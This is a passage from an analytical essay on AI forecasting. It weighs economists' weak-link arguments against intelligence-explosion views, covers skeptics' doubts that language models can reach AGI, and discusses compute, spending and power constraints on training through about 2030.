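Here $\sigma$ measures how easily plentiful tasks can make up for scarce ones. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the result is the same as in Amdahl's law, so automating 90% of tasks gives a factor of 10. At 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use, the factor is only about 2.7. With that value, unlimited free software would raise American output by less than 1%. Unlimited cognitive labour would raise it by about 19%, if cognitive labour is a third of the economy, as they assume.

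History gives some support to this view. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones, who points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet income per person in the United States has kept growing at about 2% a year since the 1870s, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived.

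Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over research as well as production. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In Jones's economics, growth can therefore explode, but only after machines have taken over nearly all the weak links.

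### How each side answers the other

Weak links are probably the best argument for gradual change. Aschenbrenner accepts the economists' model but replies that a takeoff requires AI to automate only AI research, a tiny part of the economy. Other jobs, such as cutting hair, might not be automated by then. AI researchers work on computers, so slow progress in robotics and most regulations needn't delay the automation of their work. He expects the last few skills to be hard to automate, but thinks this would delay a takeoff by only a couple of years.

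He also expects AI to speed up the part that Amdahl's law treats as fixed. For the programmer from earlier, whose experiments ran for six days, instant code made the project at most about 1.7 times as fast. But if AI also designed experiments so well that she needed a fifth of the machine time, each round would take 1.2 days instead of ten, and the project would go about eight times as fast. We can't tell from Jones's estimates for the whole economy whether such savings are possible in AI research.

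Even for the whole economy, the size of the effect depends on how soon machines take over the remaining tasks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because it projects earlier automation than any of Jones's scenarios. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes bottlenecks.

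The 2026 LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* makes a related reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't show AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. The reply is fair, though a slow start isn't evidence for a later acceleration either.

Thorstad argues that ideas get harder to find. Aschenbrenner answers that it would be a strange coincidence if a million-fold increase in research effort were just enough to keep progress at its old pace. He thinks the initial boost could produce several orders of magnitude of progress even if acceleration eventually died out.

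The two sides are closer on how intelligence relates to computing power. Like Thorstad, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill assume that ability grows slowly compared with compute. They count a thousandfold increase in effective compute as one jump like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so their trillion-fold improvement in software equals four such jumps. Thorstad could accept that conversion and still doubt that software can improve so much. He notes that researchers have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a very long time, and that the best possible performance may already be in sight.

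The takeoff view is strongest on software, since AI can improve it without building anything physical and a company can run as many copies of a good AI researcher as its chips allow. But many copies are little use if they all lack the same skill. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such a gap. They gave the main research question of each of two unpublished papers to an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional compute for experiments. The papers' own authors then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

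The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers. The agents had proposed promising directions similar to the authors' own, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach, and they finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. One experiment was repeated using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and went much the same way.

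This pattern is what Jones's economics would predict, with code becoming easy to produce while judgement slows the rest of the work. But the experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Companies have since released stronger models. The experiment shows that judgement was a weakness of the models tested, but not how long it will remain one.

Thorstad also answers the case for software by arguing that early success is weak evidence of later success. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argued that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Similarly, rapid gains from AI-assisted research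 today can't by themselves show that the gains will continue through many rounds of improvement.

Narayanan and Kapoor would stand by their view even if software improved quickly, because they think the important obstacles are elsewhere. But they concede in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

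### Where they disagree

- Premise 1, that AI can do useful parts of AI research: both sides agree that AI can do the engineering, but not on how soon it will have the judgement to do the rest.
- Premise 2, that research will speed up: Aschenbrenner expects a tenfold pace once AI does all the work. Jones's argument suggests a much smaller gain for as long as people still make some of the decisions.
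- Premise 3, that AGI lies on the current technology tree: Thorstad lets this pass for the sake of argument. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AGI is a clear enough idea for anyone to be sure of having built it.
- Premise 5, that gains in research ability will keep progress accelerating: this is the main dispute. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think it more likely than not once hardware is included, while Thorstad thinks the evidence is much too weak.
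- How quickly very capable AI would change the world: none of the five premises covers this, but it is the question that matters most to Narayanan and Kapoor.

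## Whether today's methods can lead to AGI

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, the premise that AGI lies on the current technology tree. Other critics, including the AI researchers Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and Steven Byrnes, think that language models will never become AGI. But each of these three has another route to AGI in mind, so whether they reject the premise depends on how much of AI research the tree includes.

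### What counts as "on the tree"

Someone who says that today's methods can lead to AGI might mean any of these:

- *Scaled-up language models.* Developers could reach AGI by training today's kind of model with more compute and data, including more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success).
- *Language models with additions.* AGI would also need parts that researchers are already working on, such as long-term memory or *continual learning*, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence. Most current models lack it. If a user explains something to a model in one conversation, the model usually remembers nothing of it in the next.
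- *Any known approach.* AGI could come from any existing branch of AI research, including neurosymbolic AI and branches that few people now work on.

Each version includes the one before it, so its probability must be at least as high. The forecaster from the earlier example, who gave the tree a 0.6 chance, might put 0.25 on scaled-up language models, 0.45 on language models with additions, and 0.6 on all known approaches together.

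But the wider versions are less useful to her for predicting dates. If scaling is enough, she can estimate how much more effective compute AGI needs and how fast effective compute is growing. If AGI needs an algorithm that nobody has found yet, she can't use the growth of compute to predict when somebody will find it.

Scott Alexander's essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* tries to put dates on such a discovery anyway. He draws AI methods as a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning (neural networks with many layers) around 2010 and the Transformer in 2017, and asks where AGI would branch off from language models. He then uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb which says that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. If $a$ years have passed since the last breakthrough of a given size, the rule puts the chance of another within $t$ years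 at

$$\frac{t}{a+t}.$$

The Transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally important discovery is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. The chance of a discovery as important as deep learning is 25% within about five years. Alexander concludes that even people who think language models are a dead end should take the possibility of AGI around 2030 seriously.

That is fair, but the same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another breakthrough as big as the Transformer, and more than 48 years for one as big as deep learning. The formula also only estimates when a breakthrough of a certain size will happen, and that breakthrough may not be the one AGI needs. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for much longer than sixteen years without discovering how it learns.

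The results of researcher surveys also depend on which version of "today's methods" the question covers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey in March 2025 with 475 respondents, most of them academics. 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This wording most closely describes scaled-up language models, so a researcher who expected AGI from language models with better memory could have answered "unlikely". The respondents also hadn't seen what language models would do in 2026.

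### The case against language models

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he left Meta to build *world models* at his start-up, AMI. A world model learns how its surroundings behave and predicts what would happen if it took some action.

In an interview covered in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), LeCun argues that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. He compares the data used to train a language model with the data a small child takes in through sight. The model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available on the internet, which comes to as much as 90 terabytes at three bytes per token. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly 2 megabytes a second to the brain, or about 115 terabytes in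 all. LeCun rounds both totals to 100 terabytes.

The comparison has three weaknesses. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, so 100 terabytes of vision may contain much less information than 100 terabytes of text. Children born blind receive almost none of this visual data and still grow up with normal intelligence. The conclusion is also only about training on text, but developers can train models on images and video too.

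LeCun has a better argument, based on how fast people learn. Speaking in Seoul in October 2026, he pointed out that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, while no company has a car that drives itself everywhere (reported in IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). A company can collect far more hours of driving than any teenager, so a lack of driving data does not explain the gap.

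Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks the explanation is a better learning algorithm. In December 2026 he restated his view that human intelligence comes mainly from one fairly uniform algorithm centred on the brain's cortex, and that this algorithm is more powerful than language models (Byrnes (2026), in *My AGI safety research*). He said in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* that language models get most of their ability from imitating what people have written, while brains rely on reinforcement learning and planning. He used to say that language models would plateau but no longer uses the word. He expects them to keep improving, as chess engines do at chess, without ever matching people in some respects.

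One of these respects is learning a truly new subject. In the discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks and asked to make further progress. He predicts the model would fail.

A person could learn linear algebra from a textbook in weeks or months, because her brain would change as she learned, and sentences that were gibberish at first would start to make sense. A language model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it learned in training, stay fixed while it reads. For every token it writes, it has to make sense of the textbook from scratch, in a number of steps limited by the number of layers in the network. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing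 what a matrix is. Byrnes thinks the model would run out of layers before it could work through such a chain of concepts.

A commenter replies that the model could write notes to itself. Anything it writes goes back in at the first layer, so a good explanation could carry an insight from the end of one pass to the start of the next, and reinforcement learning could teach the model to write explanations that work for it. Byrnes answers that such notes are just another textbook, and that no textbook could explain eigenvectors to a newcomer in so few steps. The commenter agrees that current models would fail but does not accept that future ones must, and nobody has run the experiment.

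Even if Byrnes is right about the result, his argument applies to language models whose weights stay fixed. Another commenter mentions a Sakana AI method in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces changes to a language model's weights. Byrnes doesn't consider this real continual learning, but he says his argument leaves open whether some other set-up could provide it. So the thought experiment counts against scaled-up language models much more than against language models with additions.

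Marcus thinks the missing part is symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts. An ordinary computer program follows a rule every time, but a language model may make things up even when told not to. Marcus gave this example in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), where he also complained that language models lack world models. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he argues that AI companies have already begun to add symbolic methods without advertising it, for instance in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code.

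The LessWrong skeptic relies more on AI's uneven ability, noting that computers have been better than any person at chess for almost thirty years but still can't replace people at many other tasks, such as driving in snow. AGI has to match skilled people at virtually all cognitive tasks, so its arrival depends on the tasks AI does worst. A model's average score could rise for years while a few persistent weaknesses kept it from being AGI. But uneven ability alone doesn't rule out AGI. An AI that was far better than any mathematician but only as good as a skilled lawyer would still meet the standard in both fields.

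### What the results of 2026 answer

Meanwhile, language models have kept improving and can now complete much longer tasks than they could a year ago. Byrnes admits that he would have underestimated them if he had been forced to guess in advance. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, lists some recent AI achievements. AI has proved that solutions of a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. It has also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system.

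These results support the view that more compute and more reinforcement learning will keep working. Running out of good text may not stop progress either, since models can learn from data they generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. Genewein and colleagues think AI progress could continue at its recent pace until at least the end of the decade, but that current methods might equally well reach their limits by then.

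The most famous result came in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls this "truly, genuinely amazing" but doesn't think it brings AGI much closer. Alpöge guided the work for months. He and Claude also relied on Lean, a symbolic program that checks every step of a proof, and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics written for Lean by hundreds of people or more. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compares the proof to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which did not lead to much outside chess.

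Marcus was less sure in October, when OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results without explaining how its model had produced them. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), he wrote that the system might be a real step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean that would not work outside mathematics.

The proofs answer, or at least change, one of Marcus's doubts, because they show that systems built on language models can now carry out very long chains of exact reasoning. If these systems need Lean to do it, that supports Marcus's view that symbolic methods matter, but it also means that developers can add those methods to language models as needed. His preferred approach then looks more like an addition to language models than an alternative to them.

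Byrnes's position is harder to assess. He argues that language models are good at using concepts from their training data and bad at inventing new ones, and says that mathematicians seem to agree. The proofs are some evidence against this, because generations of human experts had failed to find them using the concepts in the training data. But a long search through combinations of known ideas could also produce a proof, and Marcus had heard of no new techniques or concepts in the one by Alpöge and Claude. A fairer test would be to remove linear algebra from the training data and see whether a model could reinvent it.

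AI's successes in programming and mathematics barely weaken LeCun's doubts, because he had already said in Seoul that language models do well in those fields, where the next step is relatively predictable, and that most of the real world is much less so. AI's uneven ability also remains a good reason to doubt that today's methods can lead to AGI. Its most impressive results are mostly in fields where a computer can check the answer quickly. For example, a proof checker can verify a theorem, tests can show whether a rewritten program still works, and an attack can confirm a security flaw. This concentration in easily checked fields is a serious limitation for AGI, but less of one for an intelligence explosion, because much of AI research is also easy to check.

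### Whether language models could find the alternative

As the skeptic feared, language models are already helping people who work on rival approaches, at least on a small scale. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a symbolic AI system from 2026 with no neural network. It attempts the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, by searching for short programs that reproduce the examples. Claude models helped with the code and the research.

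AlexNot solved 13% of the test's public puzzles, about the same share as the three best contest entries of 2025 had solved on a private set, at less than a 5,000th of the cost. Combined with the previous year's winning neural network, it scored 32%, better than either alone. These results lend some support to Marcus's preferred approach, although AlexNot still failed most of the puzzles on its own. Case and Danger don't measure how much time Claude saved them.

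The example is unusually favourable because ideas like these are cheap to test. AlexNot uses 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which costs $0.000035, so testing a change on 1,000 puzzles would cost less than four cents. An AI system could test thousands of changes and keep the ones that raised the score. A world model that has to learn from huge amounts of video would cost far more to test, and checking a theory of how the cortex learns might take years of laboratory work.

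*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that many improvements help mainly in very large training runs, so a small experiment could also make a good alternative look useless. This isn't always a problem, since the original Transformer was trained on only eight chips. But someone has to judge which disappointing ideas deserve a larger experiment, and AI agents have so far shown weak judgement about this.

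AI that helps only with coding would save little time if most of the time to AGI goes to finding new ideas. Byrnes cites researchers who say that when their work is very new, language models give confused answers that revert to familiar concepts. The commenter who debated him is more hopeful about AI research in general. It draws on fields with well-developed concepts, such as statistics and reinforcement learning, so AI might find many improvements without inventing anything as new as linear algebra. This is a good reason to expect better language models, but it gives less support for expecting something to replace them.

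Progress on alternatives to language models also depends on people working on them. François Chollet, a co-founder of the contest that uses the ARC-AGI puzzles, once said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, presents the remark as a criticism of the industry's focus on language models. Byrnes calls reinforcement learning outside language models a "forgotten backwater". The success of language models could therefore delay their successor by drawing researchers away, even while the models help those still looking for it. If 1,000 researchers were working on alternatives and AI made each of them twice as productive, but 600 left to work on language models, the remaining 400 would do only as much work as 800 did before.

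Alexander agrees that leading companies won't risk much on alternatives while language models keep improving. But he expects this to change within months if progress stops, because the companies would then try every proposal they had. They would already have the data centres to run whatever worked. Getting from the Transformer to ChatGPT took five years, mostly because developers had to scale up, and a successor could skip most of that wait.

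AI help would shorten the search as well. If it doubled the pace, three years of searching would achieve as much as six did before. Alexander's formula would then give a 40% chance of another discovery as important as the Transformer within three years, instead of 25%. If AI helped only with the code, or if the best researchers had left to work on language models, the chance would be closer to 25%, or even below it.

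Alexander and Byrnes disagree about what would happen next. Alexander thinks that a new approach would probably start where language models stopped and improve at about the same rate, so a forecaster could extrapolate from language models even if they never became AGI. Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), expects superintelligence to come from a very different, brain-like kind of AI, which is why he expects a sudden takeoff. If he is right, forecasters can learn little from progress in language models about when a takeoff will start, and it could begin even after those models had stopped improving.

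## Whether the available computing power is enough

Alexander expects that if researchers find the method AGI needs, companies will have data centres ready for it. Whether those would be large enough depends on what the compute is for. The premise is that there is enough compute to train the first AGI, to run many copies of it, and to run the experiments that show researchers how to build one.

"Available" is ambiguous too. It could mean the chips that exist today, the chips companies can build by about 2030, or the most computing power that physics allows. Someone can rely on chips that would take until 2040 to build if they only expect AGI eventually, but not if they expect it by 2030.

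### Compute to run an AGI

The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so people have long used it to estimate how much compute AGI would need. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives its estimates in floating point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers.

His preferred method adds up the computation done by the parts of the brain. The brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the whole brain would take between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP a second.

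By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules, so the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, can't erase more than about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put less than a 10% chance on needing more than 10<sup>21</sup>.

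Nvidia's H100, the chip that Epoch AI uses as its unit of compute, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second, which is Carlsmith's central figure for the human brain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. By this measure, those chips could have run about 1.7 million human-level AIs, if the software had existed and had needed as much computation as the brain.

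| FLOP a second for one brain | Copies on OpenAI's chips |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 170 million |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.7 million |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 17,000 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | Fewer than 2 |

These numbers are too high in practice because Carlsmith did not account for the time chips spend waiting for data from memory, which is much of their running time. But even a few thousand AI researchers that don't tire would be a large addition to any AI company's staff.

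A shortage of compute for running copies would probably not last long either. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and software cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, an AI that cost $1 billion to run would cost about $250,000 six years later.

### Compute to train one

Training a model takes far more compute than running it. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that uses about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to label one picture but took a billion times as much to train. Cotra, in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), built on his brain estimates to forecast when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. She estimated how much compute training would take with 2020 methods, then projected how fast methods would improve, how fast compute would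 get cheaper and how much a developer would be willing to spend.

The first step was the hardest, and she based it on several *biological anchors*, quantities from biology that might indicate how much training an AI needs:

- *A human lifetime.* A person takes about 30 years, or a billion seconds, to become a skilled adult. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second, that comes to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.
- *Evolution.* All the nervous systems that have existed since the first ones evolved performed something like 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP between them.
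- *Neural networks.* A model that used about as much compute as a brain would need an amount of training data that researchers can extrapolate from smaller models. The cost depends on how long the model must work before it learns whether it did well. If each attempt takes a year, training costs 30 million times as much as if each takes a second.

The lifetime and evolution anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart. According to Epoch AI's summary of the method, Cotra also assigned a 10% probability to every anchor being too low. She described the numbers as "very much in flux".

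Critics have objected that evolution is a poor comparison because training a model is more like a child's learning than like evolution. Carlsmith warns more generally that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way. The anchors can show that some amount of compute ought to be enough with the right software, but not that less would fail or that anyone will find that software.

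Developers now train models with far more computing power than the lifetime anchor. The largest training run in Epoch AI's published list is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Nesov (2026) estimates in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, used 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A brain performing 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second would take about 41,000 years to reach Nesov's figure.

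Since this hasn't produced AGI, the brain may do more computation than Carlsmith thought likely, or today's methods may learn much less efficiently than people do. People also start with whatever evolution built into their brains, which a model has to learn from scratch. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill assume that the first expert-level AI will take 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person needs, which would put the requirement at 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, nearly 80 times Nesov's figure for 2026. Companies could plausibly close that gap within a few years. If AGI required anything like evolution's 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, every data centre now planned would fall far short.

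### Compute to discover how

AI companies use a lot of compute for research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and R&D in 2025. It also estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training runs of released models.

The supply of computing power is growing quickly when measured against a fixed standard. Lee (2025) reports in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre in December 2025 could repeat the training of GPT-4 more than 20 times a month, and that one Microsoft site should be able to do so more than 225 times a month by the end of 2027.

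But researchers trying to improve the best models need experiments whose results apply to those models. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the compute in a leading training run grows about fivefold a year. A company can therefore run many more small experiments than it could two years ago, but no more full-sized ones. It may be able to test an idea that works only at full size just a few times, however many AI researchers it has.

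### How much compute companies can get

The world's AI chips amounted to more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, according to the Epoch AI database covered in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, now has about 1.5 million, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028.

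Training compute has grown fivefold a year because companies have used more chips, better chips and longer training runs, but runs can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of leading runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and that a run of more than about nine months isn't worth it, probably because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. Companies will reach that length around 2027. Without longer runs, fivefold yearly growth would fall to about 3.6-fold.

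Leading companies' computing power has also grown faster than the industry's. The five companies that Epoch AI tracks had about 6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, some 40% of the world total. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects this faster growth to continue for now. But Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the world's stock grew at that rate and the five companies kept quadrupling theirs each year, they would be using every AI chip in the world within about two years. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as chip production allowed.

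Money may run short at about the same time. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If that spending kept tripling every year, it would reach about $4 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending is growing even faster, about fourfold a year. The technology companies that build most of the data centres are also near the limit of what they can fund from income. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow within months.

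Electricity is the constraint people mention most often. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an Epoch AI projection that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Companies might get around this by spreading a training run over several sites. A one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build.

Time itself becomes a constraint as projects get bigger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) gives these estimates of how long a company waits between planning an expansion and using it:

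| What the company has to do | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

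The wait grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They prefer to fund one step and see whether it makes money before deciding on the next, so a longer wait delays every later step too. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2035, rather than in 2030 as the earlier trend suggested. Determined companies can beat these times, though, as xAI did when it built the first Colossus in 122 days.

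None of these constraints is a law of nature. OpenAI's chips used about a kilowatt per H100 equivalent at the end of 2025, which is several hundred million times the Landauer minimum if each FLOP erased one bit. A real FLOP on today's chips erases many bits, so the true margin is smaller but still very large. Physical limits hardly affect whether AGI arrives in the next decade or two, though they matter for how far an intelligence explosion could go.

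### When growth is likely to slow

Nesov projects the compute for *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of existing data, from the electric power that companies are likely to have. He projects 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 2026, 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> in 2028 and 2.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> in 2031, which is growth of about 3.9-fold a year until 2028 and 2.2-fold a year afterwards. He also expects compute to yield less improvement, because developers will run short of new data. By his estimate, the 2028 model would ideally train on 4.5 times as much unique data as exists, and the 2031 model on 15 times as much.

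OpenAI's 2025 projections of its own spending also imply a slowdown from about 2028. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that compute growth was likely to slow soon. But OpenAI's spending has since sped up, and in November 2026 Epoch AI thought that growth in training compute and its cost appeared set to continue through 2030. A slowdown between 2028 and the early 2030s seems likely, mainly because a few more years of tripling would take spending into the trillions. Very large profits from AI could postpone the slowdown.

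### What a slowdown would do to progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in compute would do to METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes half the time. In their model the time horizon $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by software efficiency $A$, and software improves through experiments:

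$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

Here $E$ is the compute for experiments, $\lambda$ sets how much running more experiments helps, and $\beta$ sets how much harder ideas get to find as software improves. Because ideas get harder to find, software can keep improving at a steady rate only if $E$ keeps growing. Slower growth in compute therefore slows AI progress both by making training runs smaller and by slowing software improvement.

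Compute and time horizons both grew exponentially between 2019 and 2025, which under the model implies that their growth rates are proportional. If compute grew half as fast, a time horizon that had been doubling every 7 months would double every 14. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections and found that AI would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at its old rate. The delay was seven years if AI had to complete tasks of that length 80% of the time.

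The model leaves out researchers, so it can't produce a software explosion. When Whitfill and colleagues added human staff, they found that halving the growth of compute would still cut the growth of time horizons by about 45%. But that calculation assumes the staff grows 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's had, so we can infer little from it about a company whose AI researchers multiply much faster.

Progress since 2024 also fits the model poorly. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, notes that time horizons had begun to double about every 3.5 months, although compute costs were growing no faster than before. At that pace AI would reach six-month tasks by early 2028, so the 2029 date for one-month tasks already looks too late. The post attributes much of the acceleration to reinforcement learning, which companies could expand very quickly while it took up only a small part of their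 compute. It predicted that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning had become expensive. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had sped up again, which suggests that the slowdown hadn't happened yet.

The model's exact proportionality is therefore doubtful, but its general lesson is hard to reject. Forecasters extrapolate from a period when companies' compute was growing rapidly, and nobody knows how fast AI would improve without that growth.

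### High chances now, lower chances later

According to *METR Time Horizons*, some people at AI companies used to say that AGI would come either soon or much later. Companies might reach it while they were still expanding their compute very quickly, but otherwise they would face many years of smaller gains from better chips and software. The chance of AGI in any given year would therefore be high during the expansion and lower afterwards.

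How much lower depends on software. Suppose the yearly chance of AGI is proportional to the number of times effective compute doubles that year. Effective compute now grows about 15-fold a year, or 3.9 doublings. Suppose also that spending stops growing after 2030, so compute grows only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.5-fold a year.

If software still improves threefold a year, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year, or 2.2 doublings, and a yearly chance of 10% would fall to about 5.5%. If software progress slows in the same proportion as compute, as Whitfill and colleagues' model implies, effective compute doubles about once a year and the chance falls to about 2.5%.

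Counting from the start of 2027, these rates give:

| Yearly chance of AGI | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% throughout | 34% | 77% | 2033 |
| 10% to 2030, then 5.5% | 34% | 63% | 2035 |
| 10% to 2030, then 2.5% | 34% | 49% | 2041 |
| 15% to 2030, then 2.5% | 48% | 59% | 2032 |

The starting rate of 10% is only an illustration, and a real slowdown would be more gradual. Still, the example helps explain how a forecaster can think AGI quite likely within four years and also leave a large chance that it is decades away, as Lifland does for the Automated Coder. It also shows how unstable a median can be. Raising the yearly chance before 2030 from 10% to 15% moves the median from 2041 to 2032, but raises the chance of AGI by 2040 only from 49% to 59%.

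A forecaster who believes in this pattern should lengthen her timeline if the expansion ends without AGI. If the chance of AGI is 2.5% a year and it has not arrived by the start of 2031, there is an even chance that it will take at least another 27 years.

### How better software loosens the limit

Better software lowers the compute that AGI needs, so a training run that is unaffordable today may be routine in five years, even if nobody builds another data centre.

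AI-assisted research could make the requirement fall faster. Suppose that training compute starts from Nesov's figure for 2026 and grows only 2.2-fold a year from now on. The time until a company can train an AGI then depends on how much compute AGI would take with today's methods and on how fast software improves:

| Compute needed with today's methods | No software progress | Threefold a year | Ninefold a year |
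|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP | 5.5 years | 2.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP | 17 years | 7 years | 4.5 years |

If AI doubles the pace of software research, a threefold improvement in software becomes ninefold in the same time. The doubling saves less than a year if AGI is nearly affordable already, but almost three years if it needs 10,000 times as much compute. So automated research should shorten timelines more for people who think AGI will take a lot of compute, provided that the faster progress lasts.

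An intelligence explosion might not last, because if a company's compute stops growing quickly while its number of AI researchers keeps growing, each researcher can run fewer experiments.

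## Whether better AI can outrun harder problems

As AI gets better at research, the remaining discoveries get harder to make. Premise 5 is that each gain in AI's research ability yields enough further gain to keep progress accelerating. This is true only while AI's research ability improves faster than the problems get harder.

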